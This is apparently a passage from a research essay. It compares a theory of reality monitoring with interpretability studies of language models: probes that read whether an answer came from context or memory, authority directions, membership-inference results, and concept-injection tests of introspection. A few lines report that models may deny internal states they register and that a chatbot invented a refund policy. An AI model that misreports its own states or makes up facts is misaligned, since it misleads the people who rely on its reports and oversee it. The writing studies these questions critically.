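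The states and countries results are not a completely fair test, because they came from exchanges at one layer, while the successful exchanges on colours involved eight. After an exchange at a single layer, later attention heads can attend to the word "rumor" again and restore the original information. Authority changed the rate at which the model followed the prompt by 45 percentage points for countries and 49 for states, so the model must have used information about authority somewhere, even if it didn't use this direction at any one layer.

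Shih and colleagues got better evidence by changing the prompt. They added redundant lines that identified each entity with itself and told the model to output each candidate answer unchanged. The effect of authority on the model's choices fell to 12 points for countries and 7 for states, but the direction still separated the prompts almost perfectly. Irrelevant padding had a similar effect. So a model can carry a clear record of a claim's authority at the position where it answers, even when that record hardly affects the answer. The same could be true of a record of whether an answer came from context or memory, so decoding such a record would not be enough to meet the internal monitor condition.

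### Instruction, credibility or origin

The direction that Minder and colleagues found is probably closest to an instruction. The researchers trained it on pairs of prompts with the same text and question, so both answers were available each time and only the instruction differed. Its value is also in place by layer 16, while the answer from the text becomes likely only after layer 24. The direction seems to determine which answer the model will retrieve, whereas a reality monitor assesses a signal that has already arrived.

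The direction can't be only a record of the instruction's wording, because it works when the prompt contains no instruction. Gupta and Gupta also found their direction by sorting the model's unprompted choices. Both directions may be better described as settings that mean "use this source." Such a setting could still be a cue to an answer's origin, like a person's control over a signal in Michel's theory. A later layer could use the setting "use memory" as evidence that the answer was recalled. None of these experiments tested whether any layer does this.

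A single direction also has trouble when the two sources agree. If support from the context pushes the value up and support from memory pushes it down, strong support from both could give the same value as no support from either. Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2025), in *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement*, found that the values for agreeing, conflicting and complementary sources overlapped and centred on zero. They used two directions instead, one for context and one for memory. The model's answers aligned more with the context direction when the sources conflicted and more with the memory direction when they agreed.

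This comes closer to measuring origin, because it can detect a contribution from memory even when the text contains the same answer. But Islam and colleagues learned their directions by comparing prompts with different instructions about which source to use, and the examples where text and memory agreed involved different questions from those where they conflicted. The memory direction seems to track more than instructions. When the researchers reduced its contribution while Llama 3.1 8B wrote responses based on supplied documents, a larger model judged 202 of 450 responses to contain hallucinations, down from 243. The effect is modest, and the researchers note that the direction does not fully explain hallucination.

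Shih and colleagues varied how credible the prompt made a claim seem. The claim was in the prompt whether it had high or low authority, and the prompts never told the model which source to use. The direction they found therefore represents neither an instruction to use a particular source nor where the claim came from.

### Trusting a claim and trusting a signal

Of the directions described here, the one for authority is the best candidate for something like a reality monitor. The prompt supplies the content, "purple", and the value along the direction affects whether the model answers "purple", as a monitor's verdict would. The direction works for many colours, so, like Michel's pointer, it doesn't carry the content. The exchange of natural values also suggests that Qwen relies on the direction when nobody is steering it. An instruction to ignore a paragraph is less like a verdict, because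 a user may want the model to ignore a reliable paragraph.

However, the authority direction seems to evaluate what the text claims, whereas Michel's monitor evaluates a state of the system. If a newspaper reports an unverified rumour that the grass in a nearby park has turned purple, a reader may doubt the rumour without doubting that the words are on the page. Their reality monitor classifies the print as real, just as it would for an article about a proven fact. The doubt comes later, from understanding the sentence. The authority direction responds to the kind of wording that would make this reader doubtful, so it is probably a first-order representation of how well supported a claim is. A higher-order representation would be about the model's own state, such as how clearly it has registered the word "purple" or whether it supplied that word itself.

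One could argue that judging text is the closest a language model can come to judging perception, since it has no eyes, and that a value that makes later layers rely less on the representation of "purple" marks that representation as unreliable, whatever the value responds to. This objection has some merit, because a verdict in Michel's theory matters largely for its effect on belief. But by this standard, any system that gives some evidence more weight than other evidence would have a reality monitor, including the earlier invented scoring system, which gave fewer points to a garbled passage than to a coherent one.

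The direction also falls short of Michel's monitor, which has to judge signals that the system generates as well as those from outside. Shih and colleagues varied only the authority of the prompt, so their results do not show that the direction also reflects how reliable the model's memory is. Its influence is not very robust either, since a few redundant lines removed most of the effect of authority on the answers about states and countries.

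Researchers could distinguish the two interpretations by changing the model's internal signal without changing the wording. For example, they could add noise to the activations that represent "purple", as Rahnev and colleagues did with the visual cortex in people, and check whether the value along the authority direction changes consistently. The noise raised people's confidence, so a rise in the value would be as interesting as a fall. If the value depended only on words like "definitely" and "rumor", the direction would be tracking the credibility of testimony. This is the simpler explanation for now, because Shih and colleagues varied only the wording.

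## Reading the source of an answer from a model's activations

Researchers have also trained probes to tell directly whether an answer came from the context or from parametric memory. Companies have a practical use for such probes. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) describe an Air Canada chatbot that told a customer about a nonexistent refund rule for bereavement fares, for which the airline was liable. A warning that the answer had not come from the airline's policy documents would have given staff a reason to check it.

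These probes matter for the comparison with Lau and Michel's theory because the origin signal condition requires something inside the system to vary with the source when the content is the same.

### Why conflicts make poor training examples

In *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024) gave models a false statement followed by the start of the same sentence, such as "Goodreads is owned by Microsoft. Goodreads is owned by". When the small model Phi-1.5 continued with "Amazon", they labelled the example as memory. When the prompt placed the headquarters of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Lyon and Llama 3 8B repeated "Lyon", they labelled the example as context. They discarded all other answers, such as "Romania" from Pythia-1.4B when the prompt placed the city of Craiova in the continent of India.

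They then trained linear classifiers on the models' activations and tested them on kinds of fact left out of training. The best accuracy was 87%, for Pythia-1.4B, where guessing would give 50%.

The labels record which answer the model gave, and something other than the answer's source could predict that, such as how well the model knows the subject. Models gave the memorized answer more often when the subject was common in the Pile, a large public collection of training text, so a classifier could do fairly well just by detecting familiar subjects. As a control, Tighidet and colleagues trained classifiers on the first token of the prompt, and these did no better than chance. But the first token of "The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention" is "The", and a transformer's vector for that token contains nothing about the words after it. The control therefore can't rule out that the main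 classifiers detected familiarity from later tokens.

Some classifiers also beat chance using activations from the false answer itself ("Microsoft" in the first example), before the model had read the unfinished sentence. Activations at that point may help predict which answer the model will give, but they can't record where the answer came from, because the model hasn't produced it yet.

Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, separated two questions that the earlier probe had combined. They trained one probe to detect whether a passage contradicted what Llama 3 8B had learned, and another to predict which answer the model would give in those cases. The conflict probe performed at chance in the early layers and reached about 90% accuracy around layer 14. The answer probe was most accurate around layers 16 and 17. They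 infer that the model first detects the conflict and then selects which source to use. That may be right, but a probe is most accurate where the information is easiest to read, and the model may use that information at a different layer.

They also found that from about layer 20 to layer 30, the numbers in the residual stream were more unevenly distributed when the model followed the passage than when it followed its memory. This difference is interesting because it doesn't depend on any particular answer. However, the two sets of cases may also differ in how convincing the passage was or how firmly the model knew the fact.

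Brink and colleagues object that training probes on conflicts between context and memory conflates where an answer came from with how the model resolved the conflict. Tighidet and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't cover cases where the two sources agree or are unrelated.

### Examples with only one available source

Brink and colleagues built a dataset, AttriWiki, in which the model should have only one source for each answer. They started with 20,000 Wikipedia pages and followed these steps for each model:

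1. Choose a name that appears in a passage.
2. Test in three ways whether the model can produce the name without reading it: in a dialogue, as the answer to a question, and as the continuation of the passage up to the point where the name first appears.
3. If the model succeeds in any test, remove every mention of the name from the passage. If it fails all three, leave the name in and remove a different one.
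4. Add the beginning of a sentence that leads up to the name, and let the model complete it.

One of the passages is about the Battle of Evesham in 1265 and mentions King Henry III. A model that can already name the king gets the passage without his name and has to recall it. Otherwise, the passage includes his name, and the model has to read it there. In this second case a different name is removed, so both kinds of passage are edited similarly.

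The researchers recorded activations at the first token of the model's answer and at the last token of the name. Their main probe combines the layers before classifying:

h̄ = Σ α_l h_l

p = σ(w · h̄ + b)

Here h_l is the activation vector at layer l, and the weights α_l, which sum to one, determine how much each layer counts. The vector w and the number b define the classifier, and σ converts its score to p, the estimated probability that the answer came from memory. The probe learns α, w and b from labeled examples.

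Brink and colleagues scored the probes by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. In 7- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen, the main probe scored about 0.92 at the first token of the answer and about 0.95 at the last token of the name. A small neural network in place of the linear classifier reached 0.96. Classifiers that saw only the text of the passages scored about 0.65 to 0.67, so the topic and wording indicated some of the labels but far from all of them.

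The comparison with text-only classifiers is incomplete because those classifiers never saw the model's answer. A simple program given both the passage and the answer could search for the answer in the passage and be right almost every time, since the researchers removed the name from one group of passages and left it in the other. The probe's high score could therefore mean only that the activations show whether the answer's words are in the prompt.

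The probe may also be detecting whether a name is well known. In AttriWiki, the model already knew all the names labelled as memory and had failed to produce any of the names labelled as context. By the last token of a name, the activations represent the name, and they may differ between famous and obscure names regardless of where the model got them. This might explain part of the higher score there.

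### Copied words or their source

Brink and colleagues ran several further tests that help distinguish between these explanations. They used SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages, and WebQuestions, which has questions without passages. The table gives results for the linear probe at the first token of the answer.

| Test | Are the answer's words in the prompt? | Does the prompt answer the question? | Result |
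|---|---|---|---|
| Fact the model doesn't know, with its passage | Yes | Yes | Context in 92–99% |
| Question with no passage | No | No | Memory in 96–99% |
| Known fact, with an unrelated passage | No | No | Memory in 92% |
| Known fact, with its own passage | Yes | Yes | Context in 87% |
| Unrelated passage containing the answer's words | Yes | No | 72% correct |

The results for known facts are the best evidence that the probe detects more than familiarity. The model had learned all these facts, but the probe mostly gave the label "memory" when the passage was unrelated and "context" when it contained the answer. Brink and colleagues conclude that models use the passage when either source could supply the answer. That fits the earlier finding that GPT-2 XL mainly copied a capital from a true sentence when it could also have recalled it. But nobody had independently established which source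 these models used, so the 87% doesn't measure accuracy.

A probe could produce the results in every row except the last just by detecting the answer's words in the prompt. In the last row, the model presumably has to recall the answer, although the answer's words appear in the passage for some other reason. A probe that only detected those words would label all of these cases "context". The linear probe was correct in 72% of them, so it seems to detect something more. The neural network, which did slightly better on AttriWiki, was correct in only 54%, which suggests that it relied more on the words.

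This is encouraging for the linear probe, but the test used only Llama, and the researchers did not check that the passages were unrelated to the questions. Assuming memory was the right label throughout, including the answer's words in an unrelated passage also raised the share of "context" labels from about 8% to 28%. Some of these labels may have been right, though, since a copying head could have picked up the answer from the passage.

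A stronger test would keep the prompt the same and change how the model produces the answer. Researchers could give the model a question it can answer from memory, along with a passage that states the answer, then disable the attention heads that copy from the prompt. If the model still gave the same answer and the probe's output switched from "context" to "memory", the probe would be tracking how the model arrived at the answer.

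The probe also worked on conflicts without any training on them. On prompts like those of Tighidet and colleagues, it scored 0.77 to 0.81, compared with 0.64 to 0.76 for the probe trained on conflicts. But its performance depended heavily on the subject. In Mistral it scored 0.84 on geographical facts but only 0.37 on facts about companies and their products, close to the 0.33 that a classifier scores by giving every answer the same label when both labels are equally common. Brink and colleagues point out that AttriWiki contains almost no facts about who owns which product, but a general signal of origin should not depend so much on a fact's subject.

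They also compared the probe's labels with the model's mistakes. When the model needed to recall a fact and the passage was irrelevant, answers that the probe attributed to the passage were up to about 70% more likely to be wrong than those it attributed to memory. When the model needed the passage, answers attributed to memory were about 30% more likely to be wrong. These increases are relative, so a 70% increase would raise an error rate of 20% to 34%. The probe could help identify doubtful answers, though many answers from the right source were still wrong. The result doesn't show whether the probe detects that an answer came from the context or only that it appears in the prompt, because both are true of a wrong name copied from an irrelevant passage.

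### Comparing runs with and without a document

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, call their method "computational reality monitoring", after Johnson's work on how people judge the origin of their memories. They study the case where a search engine supplies a document that the model may have seen in training. The model could produce the same answer by reading the document or by recalling it, so you can't tell from the answer alone which it did.

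For each document, they run the model once with the document in the prompt and once without it. They record the residual stream at the last token in both runs, subtract one vector from the other, and measure the difference along a fixed direction:

LTS_l = (h_l^c − h_l^0) · v_l

Here h_l^c is the vector at layer l with the document, h_l^0 is the vector without it, and v_l is a direction of length one. LTS stands for latent trajectory shift. Suppose each vector had only two numbers and the document changed the vector from (1, 2) to (4, 6). The difference is (3, 4). Along the direction (0.6, 0.8), the shift is 5, but along (0.8, −0.6) it is 0. The result therefore depends on v_l as well as the size of the change.

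In the main experiment, v_l was the direction along which the differences varied most across 100 documents. This gave one number for each selected layer. A classifier used these numbers and a few measures of the model's output to predict whether the document had been in the training data. Leaving out the output measures made almost no difference.

The researchers reported the AUC, which is the probability that a random document from the training data gets a higher score than a random one from outside it, so chance is 0.5. Across nine versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen, the AUC ranged from 0.71 to 0.95. Standard methods based on the probability the model assigned to the text had AUCs of only 0.55 to 0.60.

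The classifier behind these results predicts whether a document was in the training data (its membership), not whether the model answered from memory. A model trained on a document can still take the answer from the prompt, just as someone who has read an article before can still look up a date in it. A model can also answer from memory when the document in the prompt wasn't in its training data, because it may have learned the same fact from another document. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say that their method can't establish the source of any individual answer. They regard a difference related to membership as a first step. Even this first step needs evidence that the classifier detects membership and not something else about the documents.

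### Old articles and new articles

The main experiment used WikiMIA, a set of Wikipedia passages in which the supposed training documents are older than the others. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed how much this age difference matters by training a classifier on the words in the passages, without using a language model. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of the newer passages, it identified 94.7% of the older ones, compared with 43.2% for the best published method that used a language model.

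*SoK* (2024), a review of research on detecting training data, reports that a similar classifier reached an AUC of 0.99 on WikiMIA without access to any model's activations, which is higher than all nine results by Yu and colleagues. The most useful words were mostly years, including 2014, 2022 and 2023. An updated version of the dataset probably has the same problem, according to *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025).

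Subtracting the run without the document does not remove this problem. The prompt for that run keeps only the part of the document that the model has to continue, its opening, so the difference between the runs can still reflect the document's vocabulary and dates. If the activations represent a passage as being about 2014, the classifier can use that whether or not the model has seen the passage before. The low scores of the standard methods don't rule this out, because those methods measure how probable the text is and don't learn which years or topics go with each label.

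Yu and colleagues included several controls, but none of them deals with dates:

- They shuffled the labels at random, and the AUC fell to about 0.5. But shuffling breaks the connection between labels and dates as well as the connection between labels and membership.
- They matched documents by topic, and the AUC changed by no more than 0.06. But an article about a 2014 election can match one about a 2022 election and still have a different date.
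- They reworded the prompts, and the AUC hardly changed. But this left the dates in the documents as they were.

Results on BookMIA, a set of book extracts, have the same weakness. The AUC was 0.84 to 0.97, but Das and colleagues report that the extracts outside the training data come from books first published in 2023 or later, and their word-based classifier reached an AUC of 0.91.

The labels are also doubtful for the models in this experiment. Yu and colleagues say the newer WikiMIA passages date from after February 2018, while Das and colleagues give January 2023, which fits the list of predictive years better. All nine models came out in 2024, so whichever date is right, their training data could include some of the supposedly unseen articles.

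*LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) shows that a membership test can separate two groups of text without detecting whether a model trained on them. The test distinguished between Wikipedia articles held back from a model's training and articles written after 2023, even though the model had trained on neither group.

### A benchmark without the difference in dates

The method of Yu and colleagues failed on MIMIR, a benchmark from *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) designed to avoid such differences. Its AUC was between 0.49 and 0.55. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the two groups in MIMIR coming from different collections of text, but elsewhere in their paper they describe both groups as Wikipedia articles. The second description is correct. Duan and colleagues took one group from the Pile's training set and the other from its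 test set. The explanation would be odd even if the first description were right, because two different collections should be easier to tell apart.

We would expect this failure if the method had been detecting dates, but it isn't conclusive evidence of that. MIMIR's labels are reliable for models trained on the Pile's training set, such as the Pythia models that Duan and colleagues tested. Llama, Mistral and Qwen were trained on other data, which probably included many of the Wikipedia articles in the Pile's test set. If a model was trained on both groups, even a perfect membership test should score 0.5. A fair test would apply the method to Pythia.

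Even then, there might be little to find. Duan and colleagues tried five standard methods on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, and the AUC stayed below 0.6 for almost every kind of text. One reason is that large models usually see each document only about once in training. Another is that unseen text overlaps heavily with the training data, which contained on average about a third of the seven-word sequences in the unseen Wikipedia articles. *CheckMIABench* (2026) used a cleaned version of the Pile on which text-only classifiers had no success, and none of the methods it tested did significantly better than chance on Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Neither study compared activations with and without the document, and that method might do better.

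### Labels that reach the test

Yu and colleagues also tried using the labels to choose the direction. For each layer, they took the average difference for documents in the training data and subtracted the average for the others. This raised the AUC to 0.97–0.98 in the three models they tested, with the largest gain, 0.14, in Mistral. But they apparently calculated the direction from 100 labelled documents and included them among the 250 used for evaluation. Although they tested the classifier on separate parts of the data, the direction was already based partly on labels from some of the test cases.

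A rough calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that the labels mean nothing, that each difference vector consists of D independent random numbers, and that the researchers use n documents with each label to calculate the direction. Those documents will still appear to separate by about

√(2D/n)

standard deviations, because each document has pulled its own group's average towards itself. With 4,096 numbers per vector and 50 documents per label, the gap is about 13 standard deviations. The other 150 documents show no gap. Over all 250, the AUC for a single layer would be about 0.82, although the labels are meaningless.

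The numbers in real activations are far from independent, so the actual inflation is probably smaller. The problem also matters much less for the main results, where the researchers chose the direction without using labels. But their label-shuffling test would not have revealed the inflation, because they kept the measurements fixed. They would have needed to recalculate the direction after each shuffle, using the shuffled labels.

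The results also vary a lot with the setup. Even with directions chosen without labels, the AUC for Llama 3.1 8B was 0.78 in the main experiment, which used 12 layers, and 0.96 in a later comparison, which used all 32.

The work by Yu and colleagues therefore adds little to the case for an origin signal. AttriWiki provides better evidence, mainly because the probe gave different labels to facts the model already knew, depending on whether the passage contained the answer. The activations probably show whether the prompt supplied the answer, which would meet the origin signal condition in at least a weak form. It is less certain that they show which source the model used when both were available.

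### Who makes the comparison

A monitor could use an origin signal, but the AttriWiki experiments don't show that the model does. Brink and colleagues supplied the correct labels, fitted the classifier and applied it to recorded activations, without feeding the result back to the model. A later layer might make a similar calculation, but the experiments didn't test for this. The authority experiments also showed that a probe can read information that hardly affects a model's answers.

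The method of Yu and colleagues is even further from an internal monitor because it needs two runs, one with the document in the prompt and one without. While the model is answering with the document, the vector from the other run isn't available, so no layer can subtract one from the other. A person judging whether a memory came from an event or from imagination likewise has to rely on the memory itself, because they can't compare their mind with a version that never experienced the event.

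A model could in principle make a rougher comparison within a single run. If the question comes before the document, the document can't influence the vectors for the question, and later attention heads can use the vectors for both. But Yu and colleagues put the document first, so their results aren't evidence that models do this.

The researchers describe one of their experiments as causal evidence. When they added noise to groups of layers, the classifier became less accurate, sometimes much less. In Qwen2.5-14B, noise in layers 4 to 8 lowered the AUC by about 0.4. This shows that the classifier depends on information that passes through those layers, but not that the model uses the information to assess its answer, because the researchers measured their classifier's accuracy and not a change in how the model treated the answer.

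It seems not to matter whether a monitor was part of the model from the start or engineers added it later, since the discriminator in Michel's robot is also a separate part. But the monitor's output has to go to the right place. Yu and colleagues built a prototype that displays its scores on a dashboard for human users, which leaves the model's own processing unchanged. Brink and colleagues suggest a more relevant use, in which a probe detects that a model has ignored a document and triggers a new search or a check of the answer. If the probe's output also changed how strongly the model relied on a particular representation, the combined system would come closer to having an internal monitor. This would not be evidence that ordinary language models develop such a monitor in training.

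## Asking models whether a word was given to them or was their own

Most research on reality monitoring in people depends on asking them whether they saw something or imagined it. Researchers can ask a language model similar questions. If the model has a monitor, its answers may reflect the monitor's output. But the model may also infer the answer from the text of the conversation, as any reader could, in which case the answer isn't evidence of a monitor.

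### The word-pair task

*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) adapts a word-pair task much like the one Garrison and colleagues gave to people. The model sees either a complete pair of related words or a first word followed by a blank. It repeats the second word if there is one and otherwise makes one up, then rates how related the two words are. It then judges whether the second word was "external" (the task supplied it) or "internal" (the model made it up), and rates its confidence from 1 to 6.

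The six open-weight models were Llama 3.3, Llama 4 and four versions of Gemma 3, with 12 or 27 billion parameters. They did the task in three arrangements:

- Single turn: the model does everything for one pair in a single reply.
- Four turns: the model does the same tasks for one pair one after another, with the earlier turns still in the context.
- Delayed test: the model first completes 10 or 20 pairs. It then sees the first word of each pair again and judges where the second word came from.

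In the single-turn and four-turn arrangements, every model correctly identified all the words it had made up. Accuracy on supplied words varied. Llama 3.3 correctly identified 94% of them in a single turn and 100% over four turns, while the standard 12-billion-parameter Gemma correctly identified only 48% over four turns.

Models sometimes failed to repeat the supplied word, which accounts for many of the errors. In a single turn, that Gemma model wrote something else 63% of the time. If a model replaces the supplied word with one of its own, "internal" is not clearly the wrong answer. But this doesn't explain all the errors, because even when the same model repeated the word correctly, its judgements were right only 54% of the time over four turns, though they were always right in a single turn.

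The perfect scores for self-generated words are less impressive than they look. Ranjan and colleagues point out that the word and the blank the model had filled were both still in the context when the model judged the word. A model that answered "internal" whenever it was unsure would also get all of its own words right, and the models leaned towards "internal" in 8 of the 12 combinations of model and arrangement.

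### Sensitivity and bias after a delay

In the delayed test, average accuracy was 66% for supplied words and 48% for words the models had generated. In half of the runs, the models got feedback on each trial. Without feedback, accuracy was 76% for supplied words and 38% for generated ones. With feedback, it was 57% for both.

Signal detection theory suggests that models do not remember supplied words better than their own, and that feedback does not improve their memory for their own words, though the results are easy to read that way. The formulas are the same as for the faint gratings, with "internal" in place of "yes, there was a grating". H is the proportion of self-generated words that the models called internal, and F is the proportion of supplied words that they called internal.

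| Condition | H | F | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 38.5% | 23.7% | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Feedback | 56.7% | 43.5% | 0.33 | 0.00 |

Without feedback, the models called 76% of supplied words external, but also 62% of their own. The positive criterion reflects this bias towards answering "external". Feedback removed the bias but did not improve sensitivity. Accuracy, averaged over both kinds of word, was about 57% with or without feedback. Ranjan and colleagues suggest that feedback recalibrated the models' judgements and did not merely shift their criterion, but the average figures show only a shift in criterion.

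The table pools all the models, which hides large differences between them. Ranjan and colleagues calculated sensitivity (d′) for each run separately, and without feedback it was close to zero for most models. One version of the larger Gemma got every one of its own words wrong in 376 of 400 runs. Llama 3.3 did much better, averaging 2.01 after ten pairs and 1.62 after twenty. Feedback raised its ten-pair score to 2.28 but lowered the standard 12-billion-parameter Gemma's to −0.95. That Gemma tended to give the opposite of the right answer, so consistently that it must have had some information about which words it made up.

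While the models were still completing pairs, the feedback after each supplied word stated that the last trial had been "a perceived trial type". The conversation therefore contained written labels for many of the pairs before the test began, and Llama 3.3 may have improved by reading them. Feedback also raised the odds that a model would fail to repeat a supplied word by a factor of about 3.7.

Even for correctly repeated words, accuracy after a delay was only 79% without feedback and 53% with it, so failures to repeat a word don't explain the poor results. Another possible cause is the context length limit, which the researchers left at the software's default. If a conversation exceeded the limit, the earliest pairs would have been cut from the model's input and it could only have guessed. This can't have affected Llama 3.3 much, given its scores.

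If the models could monitor how reliable their judgements were, we would expect them to be more confident when they were right. After a delay, average confidence on right and wrong answers differed by only 0.001 points on the six-point scale. Llama 3.3 could tell supplied words from self-generated ones, but with feedback and ten pairs, a randomly chosen correct judgement outranked an incorrect one in confidence only about 34% of the time, where chance is 50%. Part of the reason is that its confidence differed between the two kinds of word. For supplied words alone, feedback brought its confidence closer to its accuracy.

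### The comparison with people

People usually score well above chance but far from perfectly on these tasks, and they mistake their own words for supplied ones more often than the reverse. Without feedback, the models made the same kind of mistake more often. Ranjan and colleagues think this fits Johnson's framework, because the extra detail in memories of perceived events should help after a delay.

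For most of the models, the low sensitivity suggests a simpler explanation. A model that can't tell supplied words from its own and usually answers "external" will score well on supplied words and badly on its own, whatever detail its memories contain. People are biased too, but they have a real ability to tell the two kinds of word apart. Closely related words produce more false memories in people, because a related word comes to mind so easily that it leaves little record of the effort of producing it. In the models, relatedness improved accuracy, but only very slightly. Ranjan and colleagues describe the comparison as qualitative because the human studies had different designs and numbers of trials.

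### From a recalled word to text that the model rereads

Suppose the prompt contains "needle" and a blank, and the model fills the blank with "thread". "Thread" is not in the prompt, so when the model writes it, the word comes from parametric memory.

One step later, "thread" is part of the context, and the model gives it the same initial vector it would get if a user had typed it. When the test question arrives several turns later, attention heads can attend to "thread" and to the blank in the message before it.

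If the task had supplied "thread", the word would appear in both the task's message and the model's reply, because the model has to repeat it. The table below shows who chose the word and, separately, where the model gets it at each point.

| Moment | Who chose the word | Where the model gets it |
|---|---|---|
| The model fills in a blank | The model | Parametric memory |
| The model repeats a supplied word | The researchers | Context |
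| The model judges a word it made up | The model | Context |
| The model judges a supplied word | The researchers | Context |

The word comes from the context in both of the last two rows. The task therefore tests whether a model can identify who wrote a word, which is different from whether it can tell if an answer came from the context or the weights. This is true even in the single-turn arrangement, because the second word is already in the context when the model writes its judgement. A model, or anyone with a transcript, could get a perfect score by checking each earlier message for a blank. A low score may only mean that the model failed to look up the right message.

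Ranjan and colleagues warn that a model that can't identify its own output will treat its mistakes as facts the user provided. But a model could avoid this without anything like a reality monitor, by tracking whose turn each sentence was in.

One trace of the recall survives in the vectors the model computed at the position just before "thread", where it predicted the word. Later attention heads can still read those vectors. If someone else had put the word into the model's reply, the vectors would usually favour a different word. A model could therefore compare a word in its reply with what it had been about to write, using information that isn't visible in a transcript.

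### Words that someone else put in the model's reply

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether Claude models make such a comparison. Anthropic, which develops Claude, first published the work in 2025. Lindsey showed a model a sentence and asked what word came to mind. He then filled in the model's answer himself with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and asked whether the model had meant to say that or whether it was an accident. The models typically said it was an accident.

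To get a vector for the concept "bread", he recorded the model's activations just before its reply to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for 100 other words. He then changed the model's internal record by rerunning the conversation and adding this vector to the residual stream at the positions of the original sentence, before the forced answer. The model now disowned the word less often, although the text of the conversation was the same. When it claimed the word, it also made up a reason why bread had come to mind. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, showed the largest effect, and many others showed a smaller one.

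Lindsey repeated this with 50 combinations of sentence and word and included three controls:

- He injected an unrelated concept, to check that the effect required a match with the forced word and not just any disturbance.
- He injected the matching concept after the forced word, at the follow-up question. This did not have a similar effect, so the model wasn't simply more willing to claim any word that was active in its vectors at the time.
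- He asked the model to repeat the original sentence, to check that the injection hadn't overwritten it.

This experiment is the closest so far on language models to the test that the internal monitor condition calls for. The researcher changes only an internal signal about the origin of the word "bread", leaving the word and the surrounding text the same, and the model treats the word differently. Lindsey suggests that certain attention heads may compare the model's output with its earlier prediction and respond to how well the two match. This would give the model information about the word's status, not just about the word itself.

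Alternatively, the injection may have made the sentence seem to be about bread. "Bread" would then be a reasonable answer, and the model could have worked this out when asked, without consulting any earlier prediction. A model's ability to repeat a sentence word for word doesn't show that the sentence has kept its meaning. Lindsey recognizes that a model could base its answer on anything from the raw text to a fully formed intention. The injection worked best slightly over halfway through the network, which is consistent with either explanation. A sharper test would leave the sentence's vectors unchanged and change only those at the last position before the reply, where the model predicts its answer.

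The experiment also concerns whether the model intended a word, and a model can intend to write "Paris" whether it copies the name from a passage or recalls it. Researchers could adapt the method to context and memory by having a model copy "Paris" from a passage, then replacing the vectors from which it predicted the word with those from a run in which it recalled the same word. If the model then reported that it had already known the answer, even with the passage still in its context, the report would depend on an internal record of the source.

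### Injected concepts and text in the prompt

In another experiment, Lindsey asked whether models confuse an injected concept with text. They might, because the injected vectors came from the model's responses to text. He injected a concept such as "bread" over the words of an unrelated sentence and asked the model either to name the word it thought about while reading the sentence or to repeat the sentence. To score the named word, another model chose which of ten words it was most closely related to, so chance was 10%. The repeated sentence had to match the original exactly.

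Every model performed well above chance on both tasks for the same sentence-concept pair, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. Removing the words "Answer immediately" from the prompt made the Opus models perform substantially worse.

The model seems to distinguish what it reads from what is only in its activations, but it never has to decide where a given word came from, because the instruction tells it which of the two to retrieve. A reality monitor is useful when nobody supplies that information. The two kinds of content are also probably easy to keep apart here. In Opus 4.1, the injection worked best about two-thirds of the way through the network, and it left the vectors in earlier layers untouched. Lindsey proposes that attention heads in early layers may retrieve the text while heads in later layers retrieve the "thought". If so, the model could do this task without a monitor, like the computer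 that keeps camera footage and animation in separate folders.

### Noticing that something is unusual

In the best-known of these experiments, Lindsey told models that he could inject "thoughts" into their activations and would do so on half of the trials, then asked whether they detected one and what it was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before naming the concept, because otherwise it might have inferred the injection from its own words. At the injection layer and strength that worked best, Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the publicly released models reported one.

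Lindsey tested whether the detections occurred because injected vectors make the model more inclined to say yes, by injecting them while asking questions whose correct answer was no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The models did not say yes more often. Random vectors also produced some detections, but less often than concept vectors and only at greater strength. In one trial, an injected concept influenced Opus 4.1's output, but the model did not report it. After an injection of "ocean", Opus 4.1 wrote that it detected nothing and then that the ocean remained calm.

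The results depended heavily on the explanation in the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injecting a concept raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 replies suggested that the model had recognized the concept.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reproduced the main effect in open-weight models and traced how it works. Features in the layers just after the injection respond to unusual activity and suppress later features that would otherwise promote the answer "No". Different mechanisms in later layers identify the concept. Gemma 3 without assistant training couldn't do the task, because it reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In the OLMo family, the ability appeared only after training on pairs of better and worse replies.

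That study also suggests that a model's denials are weak evidence. Removing the direction associated with refusing requests from Gemma's activations raised detection from 11% to 64% and false alarms from zero to 7%. Training may teach models to deny having internal states, which would hide some of what they can detect. So a model might register a difference between a word it read and one it recalled, even if it reports no difference.

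*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports that two large open models could detect that something had been injected without being able to identify it. They tended to guess a common, concrete word such as "apple". *Latent Introspection* (2026) also studies models detecting earlier injections.

A verdict can lack the content without being a pointer in Michel's sense, because a pointer specifies which representation the verdict applies to. If a model detects only that something in its activations is odd, that signal doesn't identify which representation to discount when forming beliefs. In Gemma, different concepts activate different early features, but these converge on a common set of later ones, so the information about which representation is odd may be lost.

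Detecting an injection is also a different task from distinguishing context from memory. An injected concept comes from neither the prompt nor the model's ordinary recall. It is closest to the noise in Michel's theory, or to the artificial noise that Rahnev and colleagues produced in the visual cortex. Recalling that Paris is the capital of France involves nothing unusual, so a mechanism that responds to activity that doesn't fit the conversation would not respond to "Paris", whether the model had read it or recalled it.

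### Self-monitoring without introspection

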